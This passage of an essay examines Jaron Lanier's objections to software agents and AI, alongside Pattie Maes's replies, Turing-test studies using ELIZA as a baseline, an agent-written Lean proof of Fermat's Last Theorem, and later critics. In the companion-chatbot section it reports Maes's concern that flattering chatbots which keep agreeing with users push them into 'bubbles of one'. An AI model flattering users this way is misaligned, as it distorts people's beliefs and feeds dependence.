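*You Are Not a Gadget* has more examples of people performing for software. Teachers teach to standardized tests so their students will look good to an algorithm. Facebook asks users to describe themselves by choosing from set options, and Lanier thought the young people who did best there were the ones who carefully maintained a fictional version of themselves. A person who knows her profile is fiction still has a self-image separate from it. The book has no evidence on whether she can still keep the two separate after ten years.

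Two studies from 2026 come closer to addressing self-image. *From Content to Strategy* examined people who used AI to help them communicate, and a few had begun to doubt themselves. One said that AI made them sound like a good communicator and asked, "is that really me?" Another participant said that AI had taught him new ways to communicate and that he could now handle similar situations alone. The doubt is a change in how someone sees themselves, but it isn't quite what Lanier described, because his users limit themselves without realizing it, while this participant had noticed something.

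The other study, *Rewriting the Self* (2026), looked at software that helps people rephrase negative thoughts about themselves. In its discussion, the paper notes that AI statements users don't identify with can feel eerie and threaten their sense of autonomy. It explains this by the theory that people want others to see them as they see themselves. If that is right, people are likely to resist the cartoon profile that Lanier worried about. A convincing portrait would influence them more, and that influence is closer to what Douglas Rushkoff feared.

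### Maes on mechanics and calculators

In a 1997 debate with Shneiderman, Maes summarized Lanier's objection as the claim that agents "make the user dumb" and agreed that it was partly true. As an example, she said she didn't mind never learning about the car engine, because she could call a mechanic and learn other things instead.

Maes gave Edge a second example, the pocket calculator. People used to do complicated sums in their heads with tricks that hardly anyone now remembers, and she called the loss an "amputation", adapting a remark of Marshall McLuhan's. But nobody wants to give up the calculator. Maes said she would happily become worse at checking the milk. For finding new music and choosing what news to read, she thought an agent should only assist, because people may want to keep the ability and the agent may do the job badly. Music was also Lanier's example in *Wired*, so they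 disagreed less about that task than their quarrel suggests.

These are good answers to a complaint about lost skills, because a driver who pays a mechanic knows what she can't do and can decide whether that is worth it. Lanier was worried about people who no longer see that they have given anything up, like a Newton owner who has come to think that looking after her mother means completing calls.

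Lanier's charge is very hard to prove. He wrote that people who accept a limiting theory of themselves "can never know what might have been". Outside observers, including Lanier watching somebody use a Newton, can't know it either.

Maes came closer to addressing self-image when she told Edge that she wanted agents to be "almost part of you", an extension of the brain that could make an individual "super-intelligent". Like Lanier, she expected people to identify with their software. Neither had measured the effect, but Maes thought it would make people more capable, while Lanier thought they would reduce themselves to suit the program.

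### Companion chatbots

In "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", a 2025 essay for *The New Yorker*, Lanier applied his argument to chatbots that people treat as romantic partners. He considered the defence that they could train people for healthier relationships with each other, but advised assuming the worst about what they would do to people. The early steps of his argument are much easier to defend here than they were for the Newton, because companion chatbots encourage users to treat them as persons and display the emotional abilities on which Kim and McGill's effect depended.

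Maes now worries about the same products. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, she said that flattering chatbots could create "bubbles of one", in which a person whose chatbot keeps agreeing with them drifts towards a view of the world that nobody else shares. She and Pataranutaporn had worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which about 1,000 people used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more flirtatious one. People who used it for short periods tended to become less lonely, while those who used it a lot each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Maes said that heavy use could be either the cause or the effect. A related study of about 40 million ChatGPT conversations found that very few people talked to it as they would to a lover or closest friend. She expected many more to do so on services built for companionship, such as Replika and Character.ai.

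She also said that AI suggestions alter people's beliefs without their noticing, and will affect "how they see themselves". This is much closer to Lanier's charge than anything about mechanics or calculators. She proposed that an AI should never refer to its own beliefs, intentions or experiences, because it has none and such talk encourages people to see it as human. Lanier would presumably welcome the rule, but by his own reasoning it can't be enough, because people attribute feelings to a teddy bear even though it doesn't claim to have any.

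## Whether software agents are real

Halfway through his 1995 essay, Lanier concedes that his objections would "surely be moot" if agents really were autonomous "and even perhaps conscious", and that denying it would then be a lie. His argument therefore depends on the claim that agents are not really autonomous, as well as on his claims about people.

He didn't have to concede so much, since a human assistant is real and an employer can still rely on one too heavily. But having made the concession, he attacked the best-known reason for thinking a machine could be intelligent, the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human.

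### The judge who may have changed

Lanier's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The Turing test measures whether a human judge can tell a machine from a person.
2. A machine that used to fail might start to pass because it has improved, or because people have become worse at telling the difference.
3. At the start, humans are the more flexible party, so they may well be the ones who changed.
4. Nothing in the test reveals which of the two happened.

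A pass might therefore show humans getting "stupider" instead of computers getting "smarter". In *Mindless Thought Experiments*, an undated essay on his website, Lanier writes that "today" it was more likely than not that the person had changed, because even AI developers agreed that humans were more mentally agile than any existing software.

Lanier makes two mistakes about Turing, though neither affects his argument about the judge. He says Turing devised the test as an escape into a fantasy of intelligence without a body, after the British government had imprisoned him for homosexuality and made him take female hormones. But Turing published the test in 1950 and wasn't convicted until 1952, when the court gave him probation instead of prison on condition that he accept hormone treatment. Lanier also says Turing claimed that a machine that passes the test deserves the same status as a person,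 but Turing offered the test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think.

### ELIZA as a yardstick

Lanier didn't think the test could separate the two explanations, but keeping an old program in the test is a fairly simple way to do it. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s, still follows fixed rules, so if it starts to fool more people, the people have changed.

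Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, put ELIZA and modern language models before the same group of judges. Each judge had a split screen and five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a program, and then had to say which was the person. Guessing would pick the program half the time. The researchers told some of the models to adopt a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, judges took the program for the human at these rates:

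| Program | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

If the judges had simply become easy to fool, ELIZA would have fooled them too. Lowered standards alone can't produce a gap of 50 percentage points between two programs that face the same pool of judges under the same rules, so the programs themselves must differ.

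Lowered standards could still explain part of GPT-4.5's score, because a judge who expects little of a conversation might accept a good imitation and still catch ELIZA. ELIZA's results over time are some evidence against this. It passed 22% of the time in both of Jones and Bergen's earlier tests, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), where judges talked to one partner at a time. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when Jones and Bergen later gave judges 15 minutes instead of five, ELIZA passed 17% of the time and the newer GPT-5 passed 59%. The designs differ and the tests cover only a few years, but judges don't seem to be getting more gullible.

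People can also adapt in the other direction. In the 2023 test, those who had played more games or knew more about language models were better at spotting the programs. The 2026 study, however, found no consistent effect of such knowledge.

Lanier has a stronger case when he doubts that the test measures intelligence. Lanier (2023), in *Oy AI*, an essay for *Tablet*, calls AI the only scientific project "defined by theatrical criteria", and the persona results support him. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when the researchers told it to play a shy young person, although the instruction did not make it more intelligent. GPT-4o was far more capable than ELIZA at almost everything but did no better on this test. A perfect imitation of a person should score 50%, but GPT-4.5 scored 73%. Judges found it more convincing than actual people, so the score partly reflects what they expect people to sound like.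 Bergen told Dolan that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

The result also depends on the language and the medium. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a test in Finnish, judges were right in 17 of 36 completed games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, which is about chance. With speech instead of text, people were still right 73% of the time in *Human or Machine?* (2026). The same study also tested nine AI models as judges, which would remove the human judge Lanier distrusts, but they were right only 45% of the time on average.

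### Work that nobody has to judge

A better way to remove the judge is to set a task with a definite answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier ones, however persuasive the proof looks to a human reader. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

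Nobody lowered a standard to accept the agents' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that the theorem was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalize. Buzzard had been leading his own attempt since 2024, using a more modern proof. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Andrew Wiles's argument, so the main mathematical ideas came from people, but no complete version in Lean existed for the agents to copy. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the result.

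These results settle whether a program can do difficult work correctly, and they largely settle whether it can do so without step-by-step commands. The Fermat agents worked "largely autonomously", according to Anthropic, though a researcher chose the goal. The results don't show whether the agents have conscious experience, because as far as anyone can tell from the proofs, a program could produce them without feeling anything.

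Lanier's concession combines autonomy and consciousness in one phrase. In *Mindless Thought Experiments* he also blurs "smart" and "conscious", though he says he is only following his opponents' usage and profoundly disagrees with it. If being real means acting unattended, agents are now real, and by his own concession his objections are moot. That conclusion goes too far, because a user can still defer too much to a capable program. If being real requires consciousness, the Fermat proof is irrelevant to whether agents are real.

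Some of Lanier's technical predictions have done badly. He wrote in *Mindless Thought Experiments* that there was "no functional gain" in making a program intelligent, and that belief in AI might prevent conscious computers from appearing, because people would adapt to bad software instead of fixing it. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) expected hardware to keep improving while software stayed mediocre, until maintaining software took up nearly everyone's time on "a planet of helpdesks". But people who believed in AI have since built software that wrote 13 million lines of correct proof.

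### What nobody can measure

Lanier's opponents told him that anyone who rejects AI must be a dualist, someone who thinks minds or souls exist separately from matter. He replied that he was happy to assume science would one day measure, and even control, every tiny thought and feeling in a brain, but that experience itself would still be unmeasured. He argued that experience could never be part of science, yet a philosophy that left it out for simplicity would be like a physics that left out gravity.

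They also accused him of giving humans a special place, as the church had once given the earth. He said he was only "avoiding judgment about what I cannot measure of myself" and staying optimistic about what he might be.

The first answer clears him of believing in souls, though many philosophers would still call it a kind of dualism. The second answer causes him more trouble, because if nobody can measure experience, nobody can measure its absence in a machine. Someone avoiding judgment would say he didn't know whether agents had experience, but Lanier attacks all agents "on the basis that they do not exist".

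*Mindless Thought Experiments* tries to fill this gap by showing that belief in conscious software leads to absurdity. Suppose a surgeon replaced your neurons one by one, first with chips and then with software, and you stayed conscious throughout. Your mind would now be a long series of numbers. Suppose you then recorded the position of every raindrop in a storm, and searched through all possible computers until you found one that reads those positions as a program equivalent to your brain. Anyone who thinks that the right program is enough for consciousness seems forced to say that the storm is conscious and that it is you.

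The argument's weak point is that the raindrops match a brain only because somebody searched for a computer to fit them. A brain goes on responding sensibly when something unexpected happens, but a gust of wind would spoil the raindrops' match. Lanier expects objections like this and keeps changing the example, from raindrops to asteroids that pull on each other. He points out that his opponents all reject the argument at different stages, which is a fair sign that they have no agreed theory of consciousness. But it doesn't show that software can't be conscious, and he says himself that he doesn't "claim to know for certain where consciousness is or isn't".

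### Three rules

Lanier sums up the 1995 essay in three rules. People should treat computers as nothing more than "fancy conduits to bring people together". They should never treat information as real on its own, because it has meaning only when people use it, or believe that software models can represent people. He compares the rules to the phrase "the pursuit of happiness", which he thinks marks off a part of life that American law can't reach or define.

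An experiment can't refute the rules if they are read as limits that people choose to observe, but each rule also implies something about what computers do. A computer that checks a proof is plainly more than a conduit. Lanier himself wrote in *Oy AI* that software tools such as scientific simulations are essential for the big problems.

Lanier's rule about information holds up better. In 2000 he remarked that Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, since a computer needs a culture around it to count as a computer. Probably nobody will ever read all of Claude's proof, but it matters because mathematicians care about the theorem. Still, information can now have effects without a human reader, even if only people care about those effects. For example, a shopping agent can spend someone's money based on a product description that no person has read.

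The last rule matters most for agents, because a user profile is a model of a person. *Who are you?* (2026) adapts Turing's game to models that imitate a particular individual, and notes that most earlier work compared a model's survey answers, or its decisions in economic games, with the real person's. A model that matches someone's answers represents something about them. Lanier's rule is easy to defend if it means that no model captures a whole person, but agent builders can accept that and keep building agents, since a music recommender only has to model a person's taste in music.

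### From agents to "There Is No A.I."

By 2000 Lanier was treating "intelligent agents" as the latest name for a failed project previously sold as "expert systems". *One Half a Manifesto* attacks a wider set of beliefs, which he calls "cybernetic totalism", including the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information. He also admits more openly than before that his own view isn't a scientific finding. He writes that each person draws a "circle of empathy" around the things that deserve respect and rights, and that leaving computers outside his own circle is a personal choice based partly on faith.

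The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. He wrote that computers could already emulate clusters of neurons in detail, and asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle, the philosopher who argued that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. Kurzweil complained that Lanier, like Searle, just assumes his conclusion. This is a little unfair, since Lanier had said that his choice rested on faith, but it does apply to his flat statement that AI is "based on an intellectual mistake".

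Kurzweil also denied that any machine had passed the Turing test, and said that the annual contest Lanier mentioned was too narrow to count. Lanier's point was that people pass the test on the machine's behalf every day, whenever they put up with stupid software; he hadn't claimed that anyone had won the contest. The two men largely agreed about experience, since Kurzweil also thought that no device could detect it without built-in philosophical assumptions.

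The philosopher Daniel Dennett responded less patiently to the manifesto, telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to", as Jacques Du Pasquier quoted him on a mailing list in 2002. By Lanier's account, Dennett had told him in earlier debates that humans were simply specialized computers, and Lanier used to retort that even an illusion is an experience.

Lanier published *There Is No A.I.* (2023) in *The New Yorker* when chatbots were already impressive and he was working at Microsoft. He didn't deny that the technology worked. He told Florence Read of UnHerd that it was a "giant mash-up of human expression" and that people should think of it as a form of social collaboration. In his view, if a chatbot says something disturbing, its makers should be able to trace the words back to a source such as a soap opera. If it produces something valuable, he thinks the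 people whose work mattered most should get paid.

Lanier still argued that the judge in a Turing test might have become stupid, but he now called the sentience of others, human or machine, "always a matter of faith". His reasons for putting that faith in people were practical. He compared AI to the flight software in the Boeing 737 Max, and blamed the plane's two fatal crashes on how Boeing had sold the software, withheld information about it and trained pilots. He thought that telling people a chatbot is a companion they can trust would invite the same kind of disaster. Read asked whether this was just a comforting way to talk about something people couldn't control. Lanier said it was the mystical way of talking about AI that let people avoid responsibility.

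This is a much better position than the one he took in 1995, because a more capable machine doesn't refute it. The Fermat proof fits it well, since the agents worked from an argument by Wiles and an exposition by other mathematicians, all of whom Lanier would want to credit. But he also told Read that the models have "no fundamental representation" inside them and can only mash things up to fit a pattern. Lean doesn't accept text that merely resembles a proof, so if the agents were only mashing things up, they did it in a way that kept 29,500 theorems consistent with each other.

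The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also reject the term "artificial intelligence" in their book *The AI Con* (2025), but for different reasons. They regard it as a marketing label that leads people to see understanding and agency where neither exists, while a few companies gain power by automating work and relying on poorly paid data workers. Lanier had made a related point on Edge, where he compared AI to a religion whose priests get rich. Translators supply the examples that translation software depends on, but the money goes to whoever runs the computers. Lanier's main concern, though, is what people believe about themselves, and he expects the new programs to be useful if people describe them properly. Bender and Hanna are more concerned with who profits and who loses, and recommend refusing systems that don't meet basic standards.

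They also maintain that current systems generate text and don't reason. This claim is hard to reconcile with the Fermat proof, unless reasoning requires more than reaching correct conclusions by valid steps. Their argument about labour doesn't depend on this claim, because a translator who loses work to a program is no better off if the program can reason.
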